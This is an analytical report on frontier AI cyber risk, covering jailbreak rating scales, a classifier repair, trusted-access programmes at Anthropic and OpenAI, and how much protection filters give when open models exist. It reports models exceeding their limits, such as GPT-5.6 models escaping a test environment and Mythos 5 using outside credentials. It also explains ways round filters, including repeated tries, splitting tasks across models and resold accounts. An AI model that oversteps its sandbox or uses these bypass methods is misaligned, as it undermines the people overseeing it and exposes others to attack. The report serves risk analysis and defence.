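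The ban on lowering the level prevents a developer from arguing down an embarrassing result after scoring, but it offers little protection if the developer decides that the capability gain is zero. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it was. The bypass was simple, so it would probably have scored high on ease of weaponization, but under Anthropic's reading there was no capability gain, so nobody would have scored that axis. The scale would have helped the two sides locate their disagreement but not resolve it.

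A neutral assessor could help with that. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written for the American security think tank CNAS while the controls were still in force, calls for a standing process run by the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try it on models across the industry, and match the response to the risk. CNAS also suggests four axes of its own. One, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. The difference matters for Fable 5 because the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single answers within hours but took days to extend it to multi-step tasks.

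Another criticism is that the scale leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. It compares Anthropic's draft to CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. A high CVSS score does not show whether anyone is attacking the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines on these scores.

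Resilient Cyber also questions whether people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation with its own scoring system for AI flaws. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that scoring project. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* similarly objects to Anthropic setting rules for its competitors, though it agrees that the bypass was minor at most.

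The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds it strikingly similar to the July draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The framework has almost the same four axes, scored from 0 to 3, and also measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, so the industry still has no settled standard.

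The new framework gives even more weight to capability gain, which sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. A jailbreak that anybody could find and use would apparently still get a low rating if it offered attackers little new. But the Forum stresses that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings. This is a sensible way to combine the two standards, because developers still repair the gap without treating it as an emergency.

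### The repair

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that recognises the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and that anything getting through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had expected a trade-off like this, writing that the bypass "cannot meaningfully be fixed, and any attempt would only weaken the model for defense", as Kahn reported on 15 June. Anthropic did manage to block the technique, but she was right that doing so would make the model less useful for defense.

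CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the filters from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The same department had restricted the model because of the bypass. The public has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's verdict, without the tests or figures behind it, but Fable 5 also held up in an outside comparison of four models described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

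A rate of more than 99% sounds close to complete protection, but it applies to each request and an attacker can make many. Let *q* be the chance that the filter blocks one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is

*1 − qⁿ*.

With *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. An attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 69 tries and a 95% chance after about 300. The result is very sensitive to the exact rate. If the filter blocked 99.9% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be only about 10%, and "more than 99%" is compatible with either figure.

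However, real attempts are not independent. A classifier that blocks a request once will probably block the same request again, so repeating it a hundred times may be little better than trying once. In the extreme case, the technique would always work on 1% of tasks and never on the rest. An attacker with one particular task would then have a 1% chance of success, no matter how many times they tried. An attacker who changes the request after each block and learns from the results could do better than the formula predicts.

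At a 99% block rate, an attacker can also expect to set off about 99 blocks before the first success, which should look unusual on a single account. Anthropic monitors use of the model and could look for this pattern in the 30 days of traffic it keeps. Spreading the attempts over many accounts would make the pattern harder to see.

Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better ways to report such findings. Few people can take their findings to the Treasury Secretary, as Amazon's chief executive was able to.

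Blocking requests about the flaws in Amazon's report makes little difference, because Opus 4.8 answers instead and can produce the same results. The new classifier matters more for targets that are too hard for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has not said whether it measured the 99% rate on any of those.

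## Who may use the less restricted version

A filter that checks requests can't verify who sent them. After Anthropic added blocking classifiers to Opus 4.7, a security writer at AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude about a worm that had attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The writer wanted to know which files the worm searched and where it sent what it stole, and Claude blocked the question. A defender needs those answers to detect the worm, but a criminal building a similar one could ask in the same words.

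The developer has to help both people, refuse both, or find out who is asking. Trusted access programmes check who is asking and give vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes such a programme for biology, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. Banks verify a customer's identity at the start and then watch for suspicious patterns. An identity check alone would miss a user who slowly turned to misuse, and without one, monitoring could not show who was responsible.

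### Anthropic's programmes for security work

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025. It vetted them manually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its own systems.

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which develops the rival Gemini models. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It added about 150 more in June, looking for organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but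 9to5Mac (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included Samsung and NATO.

Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first relaxed the filters only on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic divided the program into three tiers, added its Mythos models and moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier. The table is based on Anthropic's current guide, *Cyber Verification Program*.

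| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
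| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access also requires evidence of professional work, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small testing firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

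Organisations also have to protect their accounts. For the upper two tiers, they must use phishing-resistant login methods, control the devices their staff work on and run background checks. They attest to these controls themselves, so the programme depends partly on their honesty. But Anthropic enforces some rules technically, for example by keeping a team's access off until its login settings comply.

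In every tier, even Specialized Access, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, the mass destruction of data and any request that states a malicious purpose. The programme also leaves the biology filters in place.

According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation down if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it worries that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because these organisations might pass the abilities on.

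The restricted model is much easier to access than it was in April. Anthropic now offers it in tiers, removing more filters at each one. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply for one tier, Defense Access to Mythos 5.2, and may get an answer in two days. But that tier doesn't cover writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview.

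Anthropic also needs to control who can have the filters on its Opus models lifted. Opus 5.5 is available to the public with filters, but without them it did better on two hacking tests than Mythos 5.1, September's restricted model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3% of a set of published flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. On CyScenarioBench, which tests attacks with several stages, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%.

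### Biologists and customers who never see the model

In June, Anthropic planned to give a small number of vetted biologists the shared model with its biology and chemistry filters removed and its cyber filters still on. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, had enrolled its first participants by September. Anthropic described the participants' version of Mythos 5.1 as having safeguards designed for professional research, which suggests narrower biology filters rather than none.

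Separating the two subjects limits the damage from a mistake in vetting. A penetration tester doesn't need help with biological viruses, and a dishonest one who passes vetting still can't get it. But this meant most biologists had to wait. When Anthropic offered free and discounted subscriptions to 10,000 scientists, professional biology and chemistry research remained limited to its Opus models, according to *Expanding support for scientists*.

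Claude Security, the code-scanning product, lets customers benefit from Mythos without prompting it themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. Someone who only receives a list of proposed repairs has far less control over it. In August, Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools.

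A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs separate approval. It can apply to run the model itself and deliver finished reports, or to sell a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. This limit is sensible because such products would give people Anthropic hadn't vetted access to the model.

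### What Anthropic records

Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days. This rule mostly affected business customers who had previously arranged for the company to keep nothing, since it already stored consumers' conversations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives examples of attacks these records could reveal. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt until one works, and a spying campaign may consist of steps that each look routine.

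By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one under controlled conditions, for example after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The company says it doesn't train models on this data.

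Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility", because the 30 days matched a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government. The order covers models, not customers' prompts, so the match is weak evidence that officials can read the data. However, Anthropic promised in June to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse, which it may learn about from customers' traffic.

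Members of the Cyber Verification Program also have to accept retention, but organisations that Anthropic already allows to use Fable or Mythos without it can keep that arrangement in the programme for work on their own systems. Only these exempt organisations can join on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations. Anthropic lacks the record that would let it connect suspicious requests from exempt organisations over several weeks.

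Anthropic plans to store the data on the customer's own systems. Automated checks would still run, but by default the customer would do any human review. This should work well against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, since the employer wants to catch the thief, but it would work badly if the organisation itself were misusing the model.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI said in December 2025 that it would limit security uses of its latest models to known groups, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. Its models' score on a set of hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% within a few months. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes the resulting programme of the same name, which had three levels by the time of GPT-5.5. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise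 safeguards, which allowed work such as malware analysis. A few could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model built for authorised attacks.

In August 2026, OpenAI organised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's main general-purpose model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the cyber filters around it. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work, the first of which was GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company trained this model to be better at finding unknown flaws and linking exploits together, and to refuse fewer high-risk requests that can serve defence.

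Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. OpenAI trained it from GPT-6 Astra and gave it to selected Red customers first. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework and one level above GPT-5.6 Cyber's rating, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. On ExploitGym, the new model exploited 48.5% of the specified flaws, up from 32.1%.

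Applicants for Daybreak go through checks similar to Anthropic's. Individuals must be at least 18, prove their identity and secure their accounts, and the requirements include hardware security keys. OpenAI also considers the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Red needs a separate approval, and GPT-6 Cyber has further requirements, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. By default, software can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to gain access.

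In biology, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services after considering how they handle laboratory safety and security. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* limits these institutions to the research described in their applications, such as developing vaccines or analysing genomes.

### Lifting filters or training a more willing model

Anthropic's and OpenAI's basic tiers work similarly. Anthropic's public and restricted models share the same weights, and vetted users get fewer filters. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is also a general-purpose model with filters removed. The main difference is in the top tier, where OpenAI trains a separate model for vetted users.

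Removing filters doesn't remove safety training, so the model itself may still refuse an approved user's request. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses some dual-use requests even through Blue, and Anthropic warns its approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work. OpenAI's extra training addresses these refusals directly. It also adds skill, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra doesn't refuse.

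An attacker who gets past every filter on Fable 5.2 has Mythos 5.2, while one who gets past every filter on Astra has a model that is weaker at hacking than GPT-6 Cyber and whose safety training may still make it refuse. This is an advantage of OpenAI's approach, but it may be small because Astra is dangerous in its own right. OpenAI had delayed its release in August because its hacking abilities reached the critical level in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

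OpenAI's approach also has a drawback, because it creates a model more dangerous than any the company would otherwise have made. Someone who stole the weights of GPT-6 Cyber would have a model that is both more skilled and less likely to refuse. The extra skill matters more because it would take more work to reproduce, whereas a thief could easily train away another model's refusals, as OpenAI showed with gpt-oss.

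Anthropic can change its tiers more easily than OpenAI because it can move a permission from one tier to another by adjusting a filter, while OpenAI has to train a new specialised model for each generation. But Anthropic's method gives vetted defenders only skills that are already in the public model's weights.

### Defenders the gates kept out

In August, Axios reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. Access to a less restricted version helps them only if they get it quickly, and waiting times vary widely. An organisation that needs to write exploits currently waits more than two weeks for Anthropic's decision because demand is high. That is a long time in an emergency, although Anthropic gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to that tier while they wait.

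Approved users can also lose access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing Daybreak Blue to a technical fault after having it for more than a month. OpenAI's support staff told the user to verify again. The new check marked the user as ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another user reports losing access a day after receiving it, and others say they had the same problem.

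These few complaints come from people with a reason to post, so they can't show how often such failures happen, but they do point to a weakness in automated vetting. Telling rejected applicants exactly what went wrong helps impostors correct their mistakes, but without an explanation, honest users don't know what to fix. Anthropic does let people reapply with better evidence, though the seven-day wait makes this slow.

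### Intruders and misbehaving models

The opposite failure is letting the wrong person in, and the risk grows with the number of people admitted. If the roughly 200 Glasswing organisations each filled 25 places, 5,000 people would have access. If each person had a one-in-1,000 chance of having their account stolen in a given year (a figure invented for this example), and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft that year would be more than 99%. A developer should therefore expect an account to be stolen at some point and plan to limit what the thief can do with it. The expiring keys, approved networks and monitoring are meant to do this. Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for leaked login details.

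US officials suspected, without proof, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and there have been other signs of problems with controlling access. In August, OpenAI announced plans to strengthen the barriers that stop unauthorised people from joining Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). By the autumn, attackers were also using illicitly resold access to AI models. Anthropic has faced copying operations that used thousands of fake accounts. These targeted its ordinary services, but they show that some opponents can create false identities in bulk.

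Misuse by approved users is harder to assess. Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies, but its guide to the programme doesn't say how often it has done so. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that users rarely break the policies or that monitoring misses violations.

The model can also cause harm when the user has done nothing wrong. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), drawing on CyberScoop, describes incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carried out unauthorised hacks. In one, they escaped an internal test environment and broke into part of a major online repository of AI code. Vetting customers does not prevent this, and a model with fewer refusals could do more damage if it strayed from its task.

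OpenAI built a test modelled on that incident into GPT-6 Cyber's training. Without special instructions, the new model went outside its permitted limits in 0.07% of test runs, down from 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. With thousands of security professionals in Daybreak, even the lower rate could produce regular incidents, though the test used a tempting target that ordinary work may not contain.

Anthropic measured something similar in a deliberately weakened test environment, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos 5, which exceeded its limits much more often in this test.

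### Who gets protection first

The most common fairness objection to these programmes is that they protect powerful organisations first. All 11 of Glasswing's outside launch partners were American. After the June shutdown, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and in September Mythos 5.1 was again available only to US organisations at first. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing included only 200 of them.

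Early access can also give companies a commercial advantage. The first partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could learn to use the model months before smaller competitors. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to participants, which included both open-source foundations with little money and some of the richest companies in the world.

Anthropic's best reply is that when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing member. If a developer can safely admit only 200 organisations, it should start with those whose software the most people use. Starting with a small group also makes theft and misuse easier to notice.

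This is a strong argument for shared software, but many small organisations also have weaknesses that a repair made at Apple doesn't fix, such as the reused passwords in the UK institute's simulated networks. The organisations that get access last may therefore be among the easiest targets.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some researchers think Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloadable models with the safeguards removed.

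Both companies have since widened access and offered financial help. Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services with few resources, and it invites nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for credits. Mythos 5.2 is also cheaper than Mythos Preview, at $8 per million input tokens compared with $25.

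Organisations outside the United States depend on the US government as well as Anthropic for access, at least to the highest tier. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations at home and abroad. The company could not have expanded access faster on its own, because the administration had its own list of approved organisations. A government can reasonably protect its own power grid first, as the US government did in June, but hospitals in other countries face the same attackers and have no say in that decision.

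Defense Access now gives small organisations a realistic way to get Mythos, but they still need someone to operate the model, judge its findings and install the fixes. A clinic with no security staff could gain more from a firm that uses Mythos on its behalf, which Anthropic now allows with approval.

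## How much protection is left when other models are available

Filters and vetting control access only to the developer's own models. An attacker who can't get Mythos 5 may still be able to use a rival's model, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without filters. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with other available tools.

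### Calculating marginal risk

For a single task, such as writing a browser exploit, a simple estimate of marginal risk compares success rates. Let *b* be the share of attempts in which an attacker gets past the public version's filters, *R* the restricted model's success rate, *F* the fallback model's success rate and *A* the success rate of the best alternative tool. An attacker who gets past the filters is using the restricted model, and one who doesn't gets the fallback, so the marginal risk is

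*bR + (1 − b)F − A*.

On the Firefox 147 test, *R* is 88.4% for Mythos 5 and *F* is 8.8% for Opus 4.8, both without filters. If an attacker gets past Fable 5's filters in 1% of attempts, the success rate with Fable 5 is

0.01 × 88.4% + 0.99 × 8.8% ≈ 9.6%.

Opus 4.8, the fallback, accounts for about 8.7 of those 9.6 percentage points. Mythos 5 would contribute as much only if the attacker got past the filters in about 9% of attempts. At low bypass rates, Anthropic could therefore reduce the total more by weakening the fallback or protecting it better than by perfecting Fable 5's filters. Perfect filters would only lower the total to 8.8%.

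The marginal risk is what remains after subtracting *A*. When Fable 5 came out, an attacker could already use Opus 4.8, which was public. Fable 5 adds only 0.8 percentage points compared with Opus 4.8.

If another tool is better than the fallback, the formula can give a negative number, such as about −10 points for a tool that succeeds in 20% of attempts. Fable 5 wouldn't make an attacker with that tool worse off, because the attacker could switch to it whenever Fable 5 blocked a request. The gain would then be *b(R − A)*, or about 0.7 points.

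The table shows how the success rate with Fable 5 changes with the bypass rate. For Firefox exploits, it covers both an unfiltered fallback and one whose own filters block every attempt.

| Attempts that get past Fable 5's filters | Firefox exploits, fallback unfiltered | Firefox exploits, fallback blocked | CyberGym flaws reproduced, fallback unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 78.1% |
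| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9% | 78.2% |
| 10% | 16.8% | 8.8% | 78.7% |
| 100% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 83.8% |

Even a perfect bypass adds less than six points for reproducing known flaws, because Opus 4.8 is already nearly as good as Mythos 5 at that task. It adds almost 80 points for writing exploits.

Opus 4.8 has filters too, and Anthropic reports that they cut its CyberGym score to 1.0%. But they are much easier to evade than Fable 5's, so a determined attacker's success rate at Firefox exploits would probably fall between the rates in the two columns. Opus 4.8's filters also allow searches for software flaws by default, so if Fable 5 blocks a request for help finding one, Opus 4.8 may still give a useful answer.

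The bypass rate is the least certain number in the calculation. An average of 1% could mean every attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts, or that one attacker in 100 has a reliable jailbreak and the others never succeed. The formula gives the same answer for both, but the second case is more worrying if that attacker is a capable group that can use Mythos 5's skills against many targets.

The Firefox test covers only part of an attack. A real attacker also has to choose a target, get the exploit to it and avoid detection, so the 9.6% is not the chance that a real attack succeeds. The calculation is more useful for comparing release decisions, such as which model should answer blocked requests.

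It also needs a realistic value for *A*. On ExploitBench, Anthropic measured the share of exploit-writing steps that each model completed across three attempts. Mythos 5 completed 78%, Opus 4.8 40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 34%. In June, the alternatives that Anthropic tested were far behind the restricted model. That gave Anthropic a good reason to filter exploit writing, but the reason weakens as other models improve.

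### Combining a strong model with an unfiltered one

The formula assumes that one model does the whole task. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed that an attacker can do better by dividing the work between two models. A strong model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker model without safeguards does the easy parts that are openly malicious. In their experiments, combinations of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model alone.

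A developer that tests each model separately can greatly underestimate the risk of attackers combining them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that an attack has a difficult, harmless-looking part and an easy, malicious part, and that success at one doesn't affect the other. A weak model succeeds at the difficult part 10% of the time and at the malicious part 90% of the time, so by itself it completes 9% of attacks. A strong model succeeds at the difficult part 90% of the time, but its filters always block the malicious part, so by itself it completes none. An attacker who uses the strong model for the difficult part and the weak model for the malicious part succeeds 81% of the time.

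More recent tests of Fable 5 come close to measuring this, but they don't show how much combining models adds. Anthropic's automated attacker, an unfiltered Opus 4.7, could break a task into smaller pieces for Fable 5, but it could usually complete such tasks itself, so Fable 5's help could add little. A better test would use tasks that the weaker model can't do alone.

Dividing the work probably helps less with writing exploits than with many other tasks, because the difficult part is what the filters are meant to block. It helps more when the difficult part looks like ordinary programming.

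Safety training can help when an attacker asks for all the parts of a harmful project in one conversation. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 often considered what a series of requests added up to. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a coordinated online influence campaign as separate technical questions, and the model declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones had produced. Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, which might reveal a similar pattern across several conversations, but those records can't include work the attacker does with another company's model or on a private computer.

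Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that guardrails on the big companies' models won't work in the long term because of small, cheap open models and especially groups of models working together. How soon the guardrails stop working depends on how good the open models are.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best recent estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The institute had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

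It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 tasks covering separate hacking skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when it came out.

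The institute has more confidence in the results for separate skills, since it tests them with many more tasks than it has simulated networks. A model can also get stuck on a network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it is bad at long, independent work. The institute probably underestimated both open models slightly, because it didn't adapt its methods to bring out their full ability. The models' safeguards hardly affected the tests.

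The open models were also much cheaper to run. At list prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek. If a cheap model had a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, 70 attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. A comparison based on single attempts can therefore understate how useful the alternatives are, although repetition doesn't help with a step that the model can't do.

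A gap of a few months can be large when models improve quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Length here is the time a human expert would need. At that pace, the leading models can handle tasks 2^(*t*/4.7) times as long as models *t* months behind, or 1.8 times as long for a four-month lag and 2.8 times for a seven-month lag. If the best closed model could reliably do a ten-hour task, the best open model could do a task of roughly five and a half hours with a four-month lag, or three and a half hours with a seven-month lag.

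In May, Anthropic's researchers expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within six to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. Based on the institute's estimated gap of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview sooner, between early August and early November. But the institute measured that gap using models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. It warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. The estimate also leaves out Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model whose weights were due for release at the end of July. The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined that model separately in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

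Closed models have meanwhile improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. Both Astra models took it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. The tests ran with OpenAI's filters off, and the results don't show that the models could evade a capable security team.

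An open model that matched Mythos Preview today would therefore still be well behind the leading models. That gap matters for the next decision about withholding a model, because the newest one could again give attackers capabilities they lack. But the gap does little to protect an organisation that Mythos Preview could already have broken into, since attackers could use the open model against it and would keep the model once they had it.

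### How distillation narrows the gap

Open-weight developers can catch up partly through distillation, which means training their models on a stronger model's answers. This gives the stronger model's developer another reason to withhold it, since rivals can't collect answers from a model they can't use.

Filters prevent this kind of copying less completely. If Fable 5 never writes exploits for the public, a rival model trained on its answers can't learn to write them directly, since imitation doesn't pass on abilities that the answers don't show. But the rival can still learn programming and long, independent work from those answers, and these skills carry over to hacking. This is a good reason for Anthropic's separate filter against large-scale copying.

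It is hard to tell how much of the narrowing comes from distillation. If open models improve rapidly soon after a strong closed model becomes public, distillation could be the main cause, but the improvement could also come from developers everywhere adopting similar training methods, buying more computing power and learning from published research. The institute's estimate can't separate these causes because it compares only the models' abilities and release dates.

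Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, so rivals could not have copied it on a large scale without getting into a partner's account. If an open model caught up quickly, that would be some evidence that developers can close the gap by other means. Such evidence has been harder to interpret since June, when the public got filtered access to an even stronger model through Fable 5. GLM-5.2 came out that month and probably owes little to Fable 5, but its developer could have learned from earlier public models such as Opus 4.6.

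Better protection against copying, including restricting access to a model's answers, could give defenders more time if rivals are catching up mainly through distillation, but it would help much less if they would have made the same progress anyway.

### Attacks since September 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers are misusing software designed for authorised penetration tests. They connect it to cheap, efficient open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. The software automatically searches internet-facing systems for weaknesses. Some attacks have led to break-ins or put services out of action.

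UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that the attackers' tools tried weak passwords and misused the connections through which programs exchange data, rather than relying on known flaws that organisations had failed to patch. Such weaknesses are not new and can go unnoticed for years, but an automated tool can find them in minutes.

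Mythos-class models are unusually good at exploiting difficult flaws, but these attackers didn't need that skill. Withholding a better model gives almost no protection against guessing a weak password, because *A* is already close to *R* for that task.

State-backed groups use open models too. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian groups have been adapting and retraining these models for intelligence work instead of building their own. The NCSC expects AI to increase the scale of existing techniques more than it uncovers new flaws, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*.

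Neither account of the NCSC's statement names Fable 5 or any other filtered model. Some of the resold access probably involved filtered models, because an attacker has little reason to buy illegal access to a model that anyone can download. The filters would still apply to a resold account unless the original owner had an exemption. But the developer wouldn't know who was using the account, and an attacker who lost one could buy another.

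The attacks that the NCSC described are weak evidence about whether withholding the strongest model helped, because they fit two explanations. Attackers may have used cheap models on simple weaknesses because they couldn't get anything better, which would mean the restrictions were working. Or simple weaknesses may have been so plentiful that attackers had no use for a better model, and the restrictions made little difference.

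Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) provides some support for the first explanation. Researchers told Axios that restricted access had been one of the barriers keeping criminals from using AI, along with high costs and a lack of reasons to change tactics. They said these barriers were starting to fall as open models improved and underground markets sold jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services.

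Known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. An automated tool that tries thousands of passwords is easy to notice, while an attack that uses an unknown flaw may go unnoticed for months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic can observe only the misuse of its own models and that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched. The absence of a known attack with Fable 5 is therefore only mildly reassuring, and it doesn't show that none happened.

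Tracing how attacks worked would provide better evidence. If investigators found attackers trying to exploit flaws that Glasswing partners had already repaired, the early access would clearly have helped. A rise in difficult exploits soon after an open model reached Mythos Preview's level would suggest that the lack of such a model had been holding attackers back. If no rise followed, the danger that justified the delay was probably smaller than Anthropic had feared.

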